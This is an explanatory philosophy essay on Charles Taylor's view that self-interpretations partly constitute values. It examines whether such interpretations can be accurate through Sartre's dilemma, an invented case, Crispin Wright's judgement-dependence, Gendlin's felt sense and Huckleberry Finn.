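# Whether self-interpretations that partly constitute values can be more or less accurate

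## Self-interpretation and strong evaluation

A self-interpretation is a person's own understanding of what they feel, want and care about, whether or not they have put it into words. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor has argued since the early 1970s that the way people understand their own motives partly makes those motives what they are. He sums this up by calling human beings "self-interpreting animals". Most people would assume that a self-interpretation only reports, more or less accurately, feelings and wants that are already there. If it also partly constitutes them, as Taylor holds, this raises the question of what a person could get right or wrong about their own values.

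Taylor (1985), in *Self-Interpreting Animals*, traces the theme from Wilhelm Dilthey, the German philosopher who set the study of human beings apart from natural science, through Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer to Jürgen Habermas. He remarks that it may still be unclear what the thesis means or how anyone could show it to be true. He developed his own answer over about fifteen years, beginning with an argument about political science.

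Many political scientists of the time wanted to build their discipline on data that nobody could dispute, such as votes cast or answers to a questionnaire. Taylor (1971), in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, objected that actions also have a meaning for the people who perform them, and that this meaning depends on how those people interpret their own situation. He wrote that to live as an agent is to experience one's circumstances as meaning something, which is already a rough kind of interpretation. The agent's language then shapes those meanings, and an observer who explains the behaviour adds a further interpretation. The observer is therefore trying to understand something "partly constituted by self-interpretation", in Taylor's phrase. But self-interpretation is only part of what constitutes it. Taylor tells interpreters to look at the stream of a person's behaviour as well as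 at what the person takes themselves to be doing, and he does not think that people can make a motive what they like by redescribing it.

### Weak and strong evaluation

Taylor built on an idea from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt to specify which motives self-interpretation applies to. Frankfurt had proposed that persons differ from other animals in having second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Taylor took up this idea in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which he then reworked as *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). He agreed that people evaluate their desires, but he distinguished weak from strong evaluation.

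In weak evaluation, a person weighs desires against each other for convenience or overall satisfaction. Taylor's example is someone who is hungry but puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat. In strong evaluation, a person judges some desires worthier than others by a standard that is independent of their own desires. Someone who is tempted to run from danger but stays because running would be cowardly is evaluating strongly.

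Taylor distinguishes the cases in two ways. In weak evaluation, a thing counts as good simply because somebody desires it, whereas in strong evaluation people may desire a thing and still judge it base or trivial. The cases also differ in why a person has to give something up. The swimmer postpones lunch only because of circumstances, and could have eaten at once if the pool had stayed open later. No change in circumstances would reconcile running away with a courageous life, because resisting the impulse to run is part of living courageously.

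Taylor (1989) gives the plainest illustration in a later paper, *Explanation and Practical Reason*. He aims to have a strawberry ice cream cone after lunch, but if he stopped wanting it, the goal would have no more claim on him. If someone stopped caring about a strongly evaluated goal, however, this would show them to be "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse". Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, adds a similar case, in which someone eating an ice cream on a beach sees a child drowning. A person can stop liking vanilla overnight without owing anyone an explanation, but someone who did not feel like caring about drowning children today would seem both strange and frightening.

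"Strong" here does not refer to intensity. Taylor imagines being hopelessly addicted to smoking. Even if the craving were his most powerful desire, it would not show that he ought to smoke. But a faint, rarely felt wish to be honest can be strong in his sense.

Strong evaluation also needs a vocabulary of contrasting terms, such as noble and base, or courageous and cowardly. Taylor compares these with colour words. Nobody could understand courage without knowing what cowardice is, just as nobody could have a concept of red without some other colour to contrast it with, and adding a new term to the set changes the meaning of the old ones. The pleasures of lunch and of swimming do not depend on each other in this way, since a person can enjoy eating without ever having swum. Taylor calls someone who only compares such pleasures a "simple weigher". Such a person can feel more drawn to one option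 than another but has no language for saying what makes it better.

Taylor argues that people do not choose their strong evaluations. He borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man in occupied France must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice without grounds could settle the matter. Taylor replies that the young man faces a dilemma only because both claims bind him before he chooses. If his choice had created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. This argument works well against the idea that people invent their values at will, but it leaves open what makes the claims binding. Taylor later regretted the word "evaluation." Meijer attributes this to the word's suggestion that values are something we do, and so something we might have done otherwise.

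### Import and articulation

Taylor finds strong evaluation in feeling as well as in reflection, and he uses the term "import" to explain how. The import of a situation is the way it matters to a person, as a feeling presents it. Fear presents something as threatening and shame presents something as shameful. To say which of these a person feels, we have to describe what the situation is like for them, since a racing heart could accompany either. Some imports concern only safety or comfort, and a dog can be afraid of a falling branch. Others make sense only for someone who cares what sort of person they are. Being caught in a petty lie, for example, is shameful only to a being with some dignity to lose. Taylor calls these imports "subject-referring". *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, a chapter on his method, connects them with strong evaluation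 and adds that nobody can quantify them and that we understand them by articulating them.

To articulate something, in this sense, is to put into words what one already felt or cared about less clearly. Taylor contrasts this with simple description. Calling a table brown or a line of mountains jagged does not change the table or the mountains, but articulating something "inchoate, or confused, or badly formulated" does change it. In the revised version of the essay, which Carrigan (2024) excerpts in *Articulating what is latent is easier then articulating what is repressed*, Taylor holds that creatures with language cannot help articulating their desires in one way or another.

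An example from Taylor's recent book *Cosmic Connections*, which Carrigan (2024) quotes in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, shows how the change is supposed to come about. A man is angry at what someone has done. He takes his anger for indignation at a wrong he has witnessed, although he may dimly sense that there is more to it. Then a different description occurs to him: what really disturbed him was that the other person's action made him, and his own failure to act, look bad. He now has a contrast between moral anger and something closer to hurt pride, which he had not been applying to himself.

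Once he applies it, the situation matters to him in a new way. He thinks less about the other person's conduct and more about his own inaction. His feelings "re-gestalt", as Taylor puts it, or begin to conflict, and he feels fully appalled at himself. If he is young, he may not even have known that people can deceive themselves like this, in which case he also learns from the description that a new kind of feeling is possible. Taylor's example stops there, but a change in conduct would naturally follow. If he was about to demand an apology, he no longer has grounds to, and he may find that he should apologize himself.

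The change can also run from a richer vocabulary to a plainer one. In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor describes a man who sees his struggle against overeating as one between dignity and degradation. Someone persuades him to treat it instead as a question of quantity, so that too much cake isn't worth it because it raises his cholesterol, makes him fat and keeps him from other pleasures. He wants to stop eating cream cake both before and after, but Taylor holds that "this desire itself has altered", since the man no longer understands it as a search for dignity and self-respect. Taylor considers the objection that the man has only separated an immature sense of shame from a sensible wish to eat less, and that the wish itself is unchanged. He replies that the shame, once separated from the wish, disappears or turns into something quite different.

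That answer deals with the shame better than with the wish. If one counts desires by what they aim at, the man has had the same desire all along, and only his reasons for it have changed. In Taylor's defense, suppose a pill could cancel every bad effect of cream cake on the body. A man worried about his cholesterol would take the pill and eat the cake. The pill would not help a man fighting for his dignity, because his concern is not physical. Different things would satisfy the two men, which is a fair reason to say they want different things.

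### Describing, causing and constituting

People who say that words "shape" values may have any of three theses in mind, and they should be kept apart.

The most modest thesis is that words describe a value. The value exists before anyone describes it, and the description does not change it. A description can still be a great help. On hearing the word "resentful", for example, a person may notice a resentment that has affected them for the past month. Taylor mentions two ways in which an articulation differs from a simple description: it may change how evident a motive is, or it may change what the motive is. Only the second goes beyond the modest thesis, because making a motive more evident leaves the motive itself unchanged.

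A causal thesis goes further. A child who is often told that she is generous may start to share more. Few would dispute that this can happen, and it is consistent with the ordinary picture because a cause and its effect are separate. The child might have picked up the same habit by copying a friend, and one could describe the habit completely without mentioning the praise.

Taylor's constitutive thesis is that a self-interpretation is part of what a value is. Without the interpretation, that value would not exist, whereas on the other two theses it would only lose its label or one of its causes. A man with no notion of dignity could crave cake and resist it, but he could not be fighting for his dignity. Taylor makes the same point about social practices. A society without Newtonian mechanics lives under the same heavens as everyone else and only understands them differently, but a society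 without the distinctions that bargaining requires does not have the practice at all. Our kind of bargaining requires parties who regard themselves as distinct and as free to deal or not. Taylor cites reports that traditional Japanese villages rested on unanimous consent, and argues that they lacked our kind of bargaining rather than having it under another name. The distinctions need not have names, since a society may separate public from private occasions by a change of dialect or style alone.

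The exact name for the thesis is partial constitution, because interpretation is only one of several things that make up a value. A person's feelings also help constitute it, and they may not change to match a description that doesn't fit them.

The case for constitution, as against mere causation, rests much more on what it takes to say which motive a person has than on the observation that vocabularies and feelings change together. Taylor's main observation in 1971 was that a subtler vocabulary of the emotions makes people's emotional lives subtler, not just their descriptions of them. A powerful novel may give a reader the picture of an emotion he had not been aware of, and there is no neat line between his being better able to identify it and his being newly able to feel it. A defender of the causal thesis can accept all this and say that the novel trained the reader. The case of the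 overeater is harder to explain causally, because nobody can say how the overeater's old desire differs from his new one without saying how he understands each.

Taylor returned to the subject at greater length in *The Language Animal* (2016), where he argues that language helps to constitute feelings and moral meanings. A sympathetic reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds that he wavers between opposing people who think that thought does not depend on language and opposing people who think that language is basically for describing. The reviewer points out that Donald Davidson, one of the philosophers Taylor attacks, held that thought requires language but still treated language as fundamentally descriptive. If that combination is coherent, showing that people need words to think about their values does not show that the words are part of the values.

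### Which values the thesis covers

The thesis is most plausible for values that people hold in the contrastive terms of strong evaluation, such as honesty, dignity, or devotion to a cause or a community. It extends to emotions like shame and indignation, whose imports involve a view of what is worthy. Taylor thinks the deepest of these evaluations make up a person's identity, so that someone who lost them would break down as a person. He also thinks they are the least clear and articulated, which leaves the most room for putting them into words to change them.

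Simple likings are not strong evaluations. Hunger, or a taste for strawberry over vanilla, does not depend on how the person understands it. Meijer quotes Ruth Abbey, a commentator on Taylor, as saying that many choices involve no sense of higher or lower. The same object can fall on either side of this distinction. Cake is a simple pleasure to most people but was a matter of degradation to Taylor's overeater. Taylor even lists the man's craving for cake among the things that redescription alters, although his argument concerns only the wish to resist it.

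The American philosopher Owen Flanagan objected to this looseness. He argued that if any judgement of better and worse will do, then a person convinced that her style or social class is superior is a strong evaluator too. Meijer accepts this consequence, noting that Taylor allowed for aesthetic kinds of strong evaluation, but he adds the condition that she must regard the style as something one ought to value even if one does not. This condition seems right. It makes the scope of the thesis depend on how a person holds a value, so the same preference for well-cut clothes may be a liking in one person and a strong evaluation in another.

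The thesis is also not about what is worth valuing. A person's self-interpretation may partly constitute their devotion to courage without making courage admirable. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor describes strong evaluations as answering to standards independent of our desires and choices. In *Strong Evaluations*, Chernilo (2017) reads him as holding that the goods people care about exist before any one person identifies with them, but that each person articulates them in light of their own life. Two people can therefore be devoted to the same good and still have different values because they understand their devotion differently.

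## The argument that there is nothing to get right

If people's understanding of their values helps to make those values what they are, it is hard to see how they could misunderstand them. Someone who names a boat *Aurora* cannot get the name wrong, because the boat had no name until then. A person who comes to see their work as a vocation may be doing something similar. The argument runs as follows:

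1. A self-interpretation is accurate or inaccurate only if it concerns a fact that is independent of it, meaning a fact that would be the same whether or not the person interpreted themselves that way.
2. A person's self-interpretation partly constitutes the values it concerns.
3. If a self-interpretation partly constitutes a value, the facts about that value are not independent of it.
4. So no self-interpretation of a person's own values is accurate or inaccurate.

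The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks people can be wrong about their own values has to reject at least one premise. Premise 2 is Taylor's thesis, and people who think words only describe feelings, or only cause them, will reject it.

Those who accept Taylor's thesis have to answer the argument in another way. Some reject premise 3 because feelings can resist a description. If interpretation makes up only part of a value, the rest may fail to fit it. Others reject premise 1 because we can judge a change of self-interpretation as a gain or a loss without comparing either version with an independent fact. Under Taylor's best account principle, the terms that make best sense of a life after criticism have the strongest claim to be real, and this does not require facts independent of interpretation. People who treat acceptance as the test replace the independent fact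 with a further judgement by the same person. Philosophers such as Richard Moran, who think that we often settle our attitudes by making up our minds, can treat "I value honesty" as a commitment, which a person gets wrong by failing to keep it.

A statement can partly constitute the fact it reports and still be wrong. Someone who writes "there are forty words on this page" adds seven words to the page, so the sentence helps to constitute the fact it reports, but the writer may still have miscounted. Premises 1 and 3 therefore cannot both hold for statements in general. A defender of the argument has to say that values are a special case, in which the interpretation leaves nothing for the person to get wrong.

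### Two models that Taylor rejects

Taylor recognized the difficulty in 1971 and responded by rejecting two simple models of how feelings relate to the words for them. On one model, the words label feelings that already exist, and those feelings would differ from each other in the same ways even if nobody had words for them. As evidence against this model, he offered the example of a powerful novel that widens what its reader can feel.

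On the other model, believing that you feel something makes it so. Taylor replied that neither other people nor we ourselves can force just any new definition of our feelings on us. Even when someone gladly adopts a description, others may judge it inauthentic, in bad faith or wrong-headed. Taylor held that these judgements may be mistaken but are "not in principle illicit".

Taylor thought each model had something right. People try to be lucid about themselves and admire others who manage it, which suggests that there is something to be lucid about. But a person who becomes lucid also changes morally, and this "changes the object known". Taylor therefore saw error about oneself as both a failure to match the facts and a kind of self-delusion or repression, and so as a defect in feeling as much as in knowledge.

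In Taylor's example, a man who struggles to resist cream cake can see the struggle as a matter of dignity or of health. Taylor allows that either view would partly shape what things mean to the man, but he thinks we can still ask which is "more faithful to reality". Suppose a friend wants the man to think about cholesterol and stop talking about degradation. The friend thinks the man is mistaken, but not in the way he would be if he called a truck a car. On the friend's rather crude Freudian theory, a childhood fear of punishment, or of losing his parents' love, has attached itself to being fat, and it now affects how he experiences food. If he recognised the fear, he would also see that he is in no danger of losing anyone's love. The man could answer that the friend is the one with the illusion, and that people give up talk of dignity when they lose their moral nerve. Taylor leaves the dispute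 open, but both men assume that an interpretation can distort the life it shapes.

The fact that people criticise each other's self-interpretations does not yet answer the argument, because anyone who accepts its conclusion thinks that these critics are confused. The failure of forced definitions is better evidence. If describing a feeling were enough to create it, people should be able to think their way into any feeling they liked. But forced definitions may fail because feelings take time to follow. A description that doesn't change how someone feels this week might do so after a year of repetition.

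Taylor also noticed that a correct interpretation of a person may stop being correct once that person adopts it. If an explanation is clearer than someone's own understanding of what they are doing, accepting it will change how they behave, so the explanation is "crucially out of phase" with what it explains. For example, "You are only protecting your pride" is true of the man who mistook his hurt pride for indignation, but it becomes at best half true once he accepts it and is appalled at himself.

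### Sartre's student

Some philosophers hold a bolder view than Taylor's, on which people make their values by choosing them. Sartre (1946) defended it in the lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* with the example of a student who had come to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. (Taylor borrows this dilemma but has the student wanting to join the Resistance.) But his mother, whose husband was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, lived only for him. He was sure to help her by staying, whereas if he left he might get stuck in a Spanish camp or spend the war filling in forms.

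Sartre argued that no moral doctrine could settle the student's choice. Christianity requires him to love his neighbour, but doesn't specify whether he owes more to his mother or to the soldiers. Kant's rule that we must treat people as ends, and not as means, counts against both options, because he risks using somebody as a means whichever he chooses.

The student then proposed to go by his feelings and stay if he loved his mother enough to sacrifice everything else for her. On this proposal, his self-interpretation could be right about how much he loved her. Sartre rejected it. A man may say that he loves a friend enough to give up a certain sum of money for him, but he cannot prove it until he has done so. Likewise, the student could show how strong his love was only by staying, so he could not appeal to that love as his reason to stay. Sartre concluded that "feeling is formed by the deeds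 that one does", and he told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

Sartre infers too quickly what a feeling is from how we find out about it. Even if only the gift can prove the man's love for his friend, the love may have existed before the gift. And the student could be mistaken even on Sartre's own view. If he said he loved his mother enough to stay and then left for England, his actions would show that what he said was false.

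Taylor supports his reply that both claims bind the student before he chooses with a version of the story that leaves out the war. In this version, the young man can stay with his ailing mother or go on holiday to the Riviera. Plainly he should stay. But according to the theory of radical choice, staying becomes his duty, and leaving becomes selfish, only through his choice. Taylor asks what this choice could consist in. If the young man simply finds himself packing, he has hardly chosen. If he becomes increasingly convinced that he owes it to his mother to stay, he is recognising an obligation and not creating one. Nor can he choose to stay because he thinks he owes it to her, since that thought is supposed to result from the choice.

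So he can only compare how strongly the two options attract him, like a simple weigher. If he goes on to call one of them nobler, he is presenting a preference as a moral judgement. Taylor argues that if the chooser disregarded his preferences altogether, nobody could recognise what he did as a choice. Taylor adds that Sartre admires people who face up to their freedom, looks down on those who hide from it, and does not think this admiration is itself just a choice.

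None of this affects the argument about self-interpretation. Premise 2 requires only that the student's obligations depend on how he understands being a son, and they may do so even if they exist before his decision.

### Mara and three kinds of accuracy

An invented case will help separate some things that "accurate" might mean here. Mara's father is losing his sight. Most evenings she drives to his flat, cooks for him and reads him his post. When friends ask why she does so much, she tells them it is her duty. After two years, a cousin points out that she stays for hours after the washing-up is done, and Mara starts to call it love.

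The two descriptions have different implications. Suppose her brother, who is kind and a better cook, had offered to take over the evenings. If Mara was acting only from duty, she would have been relieved, since her father would be in good hands. If she was acting from love, she would have wanted to keep going, or at least would have missed the evenings.

The argument has little force when the question is whether "love" fits Mara's state before she changed her mind, because what she would have said to her brother last winter does not depend on what she calls that state now. But during those two years she understood her visits as a duty, and on Taylor's view this understanding was part of her devotion at the time. "Love" may therefore fit how she felt on those evenings without fitting her whole earlier state.

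The argument applies most directly to whether "love" fits her state afterwards, since the new description may have helped to produce the state it describes. Perhaps she used to hurry through the visits, and began to enjoy them only when she thought of them as time with someone she loved. In that case "love" accurately describes her feelings today but not her feelings last winter.

We can also ask whether the step from one description to the other was sound, and the answer may differ from the answers to the other two questions. Mara might have had good grounds, such as the long evenings and how much she missed her father when she was away. Or she might have switched because her sister called her cold and she wanted a more flattering motive. A change made for that reason is unsound, even if she grows into the description and it fits her well a year later. Conversely, she might consider the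 evidence carefully and reasonably conclude that she loves him, when in fact she stayed so late because she dreaded her own empty flat.

### A toy model of fit by repetition

A small model shows why fit afterwards is such a weak test. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes that we could place Mara's state and the descriptions of it along a line. Let v be her state and I the position of the description "love". Each time she applies the description to herself, her state moves a fraction k of the way towards it:

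new v = v + k(I − v)

Each round therefore shrinks the gap between the description and her state to (1 − k) of its previous size, so after n rounds the gap is (1 − k)ⁿ of its original size. If k is 0.3 and the gap starts at 10, it is 7 after one round, 4.9 after two, about 1.7 after five, and less than 0.3 after ten. By then the description fits for most purposes.

The same would have happened with another description. Suppose Mara's state starts at 0, with "love" at 10 and "resentment" at −10. If a sister kept telling her that she resented their father, and Mara applied that word to herself five times, she would end up within 1.7 of "resentment". Both descriptions were 10 away from her original state, so neither described it better, and each comes to fit if she repeats it. Anyone who checked only the fit afterwards would have to call both accurate.

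Taylor's two rejected models are the extreme cases. If k is 0, her state never moves and the words can only label it. If k is 1, thinking makes it so, because a single use of the word closes the gap. Taylor's own view lies between these, but for any value of k between 0 and 1, enough repetition will still bring the gap as close to zero as one likes. So if "partly" meant only "gradually", partial constitution would not answer the argument that there is nothing to get right.

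The model is unrealistic in at least two ways. It treats a description as a cause that acts on Mara's state over time, whereas Taylor thinks the interpretation is part of the state. This does not affect the point, because a cause alone is enough to make it easy for the description to fit afterwards. More seriously, her feelings in the model do not resist a description that suits them badly, so she would drift towards "resentment" as easily as towards "love".

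### Wright on judgements that fix the facts

Premise 1 assumes that a judgement that helps to settle a matter cannot be right or wrong about it. The philosopher Crispin Wright has given a detailed account of judgements that settle matters and are still true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces his idea to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts but disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, so the gods' attitude tracks something already there. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, which means the gods' attitude determines what piety is.

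Wright asks the same question about human judgements. He thinks that our judgements of shape track the facts, whereas our best judgements of colour help to determine what counts as red. Someone who is colour-blind, or who looks at a coat under a street lamp, can still be wrong about whether it is red, because only judgements made in good conditions help to determine the facts. If this is right, premise 1 is false as a general principle.

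Adapted to values, Wright's formula would be:

Under conditions C, S values x if and only if S judges that she values x.

C might require that S is attentive and understands the words she is using. Wright puts these conditions first because testing for a property can change it. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting in the dark on a green carpet. We have to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but in the light it turns green. If "red" meant "would look red in good light", the chameleon in the dark would not be red. Wright's formula avoids this problem by covering only cases in which the conditions already hold.

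Mara may be like the chameleon, in that thinking about why she visits her father could turn duty into love. The formula would then apply to her while she reflects, but would leave open what she felt on the evenings when she drove over without thinking about it. At best, then, Wright's account explains her authority about her state after she reflects, but it cannot settle whether she was right about last winter.

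A true formula is not enough to show that judgements fix the facts, because the judgements might only track the facts reliably. Wright therefore sets four requirements. Anyone who has the concept must be able to know the formula without investigation. The formula's conditions must have real content and not amount to "whatever it takes to be right". They must also not presuppose any facts of the kind that the judgements are supposed to fix. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why judgements and facts agree than that the judgements fix the facts. Pain fails this last requirement, because people are right about their own pains simply by feeling them.

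Shape illustrates the independence requirement. Judging whether something is pear-shaped takes time because we need to look at it from several sides, so we have to assume that it keeps the same shape while we look, and therefore that it already has a shape, whatever we go on to judge. Wright considers having several observers look at once, which might avoid this problem, but he thinks that shape fails anyway because measuring a thing can show that it isn't the shape it looks.

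Intention is the closest case to values that Wright discusses in detail. A person seems to know what they intend without investigating, and Wright suggests that this is because their own judgement normally settles it. The obvious exception is self-deception. Simply requiring that the person is not self-deceived would come close to adding "provided that she is not wrong", which has no real content. Wright instead presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, usually a conflict between what they say and what they do. A person's judgement then settles what they intend by default, but such evidence can overrule it.

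This solution is hard to apply to values. Suppose that Mara judges that she loves her father but is always glad of an excuse to cancel plans with him. We would suspect that she was deceiving herself. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) raise the question of whether the possibility of self-deception shows that there are facts independent of how people see themselves. In Mara's case, it seems to. Her readiness to cancel counts against her judgement because it is a sign of what she feels. To exclude self-deception from the start, we would already have to know what she feels, so the condition would violate the independence requirement.

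Ali Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, argues that Wright need not have worried about self-deception. Khani says that someone who deceived themselves about everything would not be a rational person with the concepts that Wright's account requires, and regards self-deception about particular intentions as a local failure that the account was never meant to explain. This may be a fair defence of a theory about intention in general, but it does not help with accuracy, because whether Mara is wrong about her father is a local question of this kind.

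Wright's account also does not cover whether the things people value are worth valuing. He finds that a good judge of whether a remark was culpably insensitive would need suitable moral principles or sensitivities. Which ones are suitable is itself a moral question, so the independence requirement fails. A strong evaluation involves a judgement about what a person values and a judgement about whether it is worth valuing. Even if Mara's word settled that she values loyalty, it would not settle whether loyalty is admirable.

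### Objections to Wright

The lecture notes also set out objections by the philosophers Mark Johnston and Paul Boghossian. Johnston points out that we can explain why Mara thinks she loves her father by saying that she does love him. But if loving him just amounts to judging, in good conditions, that she loves him, we should be able to substitute one for the other and say that she thinks she loves him because, in good conditions, she thinks she does. This explains nothing. Johnston assumes that we can always swap conceptually equivalent statements inside an explanation. That assumption is doubtful in general, since a man is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but not because he is a bachelor. It is more plausible for causal explanations, which are the kind Johnston has in mind.

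Boghossian objects that judgements cannot fix all facts about the content of people's minds, because a judgement must already have content before it can fix anything. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief, but a theory of valuing can avoid it by taking the content of judgements for granted and claiming only that these judgements settle what a person values. *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (2008) argues instead that Wright's defence of his view of intention would work equally well for shape. If so, Wright loses the contrast between shape and colour that he began with.

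In *Intention Detecting* (1993), Richard Holton accepts that there is sense in Wright's claim about the concept of intention, but says Wright confuses the question of whether we detect our intentions with the question of whether we detect the concept of intention. Holton argues that Wright's account gives a negative answer only to the second question. In the case of love, the distinction is between what the word covers and whom it applies to. People's judgments may settle that love includes wanting someone's company for its own sake, and not only wanting them to be safe. But Mara still has to find out whether she wants her father's company in that way, and she may get it wrong.

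Taylor could reply that his thesis is about Mara and not only about the word "love". He thinks her own understanding of her devotion partly constitutes it, beyond whatever her community has done to settle the word's meaning. That is a fair reply, but he then needs an argument about individual people's states, not just the observation that human beings made up the vocabulary of the emotions.

In *Response-Dependence and Infallibility* (1992), Holton argues that a concept's dependence on people's responses makes them infallible about it only if three further conditions hold: the response must be a judgement, the judgement must concern that concept, and the people who make it must be the same people who use the concept. Being nauseating plausibly depends on how people respond, but the response is a feeling in the stomach rather than a judgement. A diner can look at a plate of oysters, judge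 them nauseating, and discover on eating them that they are not. Mara's case may be similar. If her devotion is love partly because of how she responds to her father when she is with him, then her judgement that she loves him is about that response and can be mistaken.

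## Feelings that resist a description

Taylor objected to the view that thinking makes it so because "not just any new definition can be forced on us". The most likely reason is that feelings limit what a definition can do. Mara could tell herself every evening that she resents her father, but if she still looks forward to seeing him, she has not made it true. This is the reason to reject premise 3 of the argument that there is nothing to get right, because her feelings are also part of her devotion, and she cannot decide what they are just by describing them.

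Taylor needs some such limit because he wants interpreters to replace a person's "confused, incomplete, partly erroneous self-interpretation" with a correct one, and an interpretation can be partly erroneous only if something in the person's life fails to fit it. A feeling resists a description when the person sincerely applies the description but the feeling does not come to fit it.

### Trying out a description

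Someone who calls a feeling shame is also making a claim about their situation. *Hilvanes de una fenomenología del sentimiento en Charles Taylor* (Rodríguez García, 2018), an essay on feeling in Taylor's philosophy, describes shame as what we feel in a situation that we experience as humiliating and want to escape. A word for a feeling therefore has implications that a person can check. Suppose Mara feels uneasy when she leaves her father's flat and wonders if she is ashamed of leaving him. If she were, she would probably want to hide that she had gone home. But she would happily tell anyone, and she wants to go back and make sure the cooker is off. So she rejects "ashamed" and tries "worried" instead.

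A person usually starts with a feeling that they have not yet named, or have named badly. They try a description, bring the situation back to mind and attend to what they feel. The feeling may become sharper, turn into something else or stay as it was. The person then keeps, amends or drops the description, and often starts again. Sometimes a description fits only part of the feeling. If the angry man in the passage that Carrigan quotes ended up with conflicting feelings, he would have reason to amend "hurt pride" to "hurt pride and some indignation".

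When a feeling changes after someone redescribes it, the change is hard to interpret. It may come from a better understanding of what matters to the person, as Taylor thinks, or from flattering or alarming words. A feeling that stays the same when someone tries hard to see it in a new way is easier to interpret, because something other than the new description is sustaining it.

### Gendlin's felt sense

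Eugene Gendlin, an American philosopher and psychotherapist, worked out this process in detail. His central idea is the felt sense, a bodily sense of a whole situation, vague at first, that a person can attend to. Gendlin (1992), in *Meaning Prior to the Separation of the Five Senses*, illustrates it with a poet who is stuck halfway through a poem. She rejects many lines, including some that seem good, then rereads what she has written and tries again. She can't say what the poem needs, but she can tell that these lines don't supply it. When a line finally satisfies her, she recognises it as what she was looking for, although Gendlin insists that it was not already in her mind.

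He finds the same thing in a psychotherapy transcript. The client first says that she wants to leave Chicago because of the noise, which feels like darts hitting her body. Later she says that she hesitates to rely on the therapist, as if she were not allowed to want his support. The therapist asks whether this has to do with her father. After a silence she says that it doesn't and that this feels different, and then, with difficulty, she connects it with her mother. She adds that a part of her that is always on guard could maybe rest if she could trust something. When the therapist repeats this without the "maybe", she corrects him.

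The transcript counts against the idea that people's feelings come to match whatever a trusted therapist suggests, though it does not prove that her trouble came from her mother. Gendlin also reports that many studies have found more steps of this kind in successful therapies. This is evidence that the steps help people, but a description can help someone without being accurate.

Gendlin thinks a felt sense is not fully formed, and the philosopher David Kolb asks whether such a thing can still direct what we go on to say. It may at least rule out many descriptions without singling one out, much as a hungry person with no particular meal in mind might be content with soup or bread but not with a newspaper. Gendlin makes a stronger claim, that the poet's sense of what is missing is more precise than anything anyone has yet said. But if either of two lines could have completed the poem, her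 satisfaction with one does not show that it was the only right one.

Gendlin (1996), in *Focusing-Oriented Psychotherapy*, uses the felt sense as a practical test of interpretations. He imagines someone at a party who wants to approach an attractive stranger and finds it almost impossible. This person might blame an overactive superego or an old fear of rejection, be fully convinced by the explanation, and remain as awkward as before. Gendlin calls this a dead end. He advises therapists to check whether an interpretation changes how the client physically feels the problem, and usually to discard it if it doesn't, even if the client agrees with it.

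This may be a sensible way to find out whether therapy is working, but it is too strict as a test of accuracy. The person at the party may really have an old fear of rejection, and knowing what one is afraid of may not reduce the fear, just as knowing that a leg is broken does not mend it. A description can leave a feeling unchanged because the description was already true. The fear would resist a different description, such as "I'm not nervous, I'm just not interested".

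### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers have long discussed a fictional case in which a boy's feelings conflict with his account of himself. In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in Missouri believing that slaves are property, so he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him.

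When Huck decides to report Jim, he at once feels happy and "light as a feather". He sets off for the shore in a canoe, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he calls himself a coward and decides that there is no use in trying to learn to do right.

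Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means any fellow-feeling. He points out that Huck can give arguments for turning Jim in but none for protecting him, and that when the moment comes Huck fails to do what he thinks is right. On this reading, Huck's sympathy persists despite everything he tells himself about his duty, but he is still correct to call himself weak-willed. His mistake is about what his duty is.

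Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks that Huck may also be mistaken about himself. On her reading, he has been noticing throughout the journey, without reflecting on it, that Jim is a person just like him. He has even apologised to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as less than human. His reluctance to betray Jim comes largely from this perception. If so, "weak" misdescribes his motive, because he is responding to a good reason without knowing that it is one. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* offers an account of how this could happen, in which someone like Huck can appreciate a moral reason through a feeling without believing that it is a moral reason.

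Bennett and Arpaly therefore disagree about whether Huck's feelings include any insight. If Bennett is right, Huck's sympathy stops him from acting on his view of his duty but gives him no hint of a better one. If Arpaly is right, his reluctance already involves seeing Jim as a person, and he could put that into words with a better description.

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Richard Holton doubts that Huck is convinced he is doing wrong. He draws on a version of the scene that Twain revised for public readings in the 1890s, in which Huck adds, as he paddles away from the raft, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." Holton concludes that Huck has no settled judgement to go against when he lies to the slave hunters. This reading suits the reply from resistance best, since Huck's feeling for Jim has made him less sure of a description he had accepted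 minutes before.

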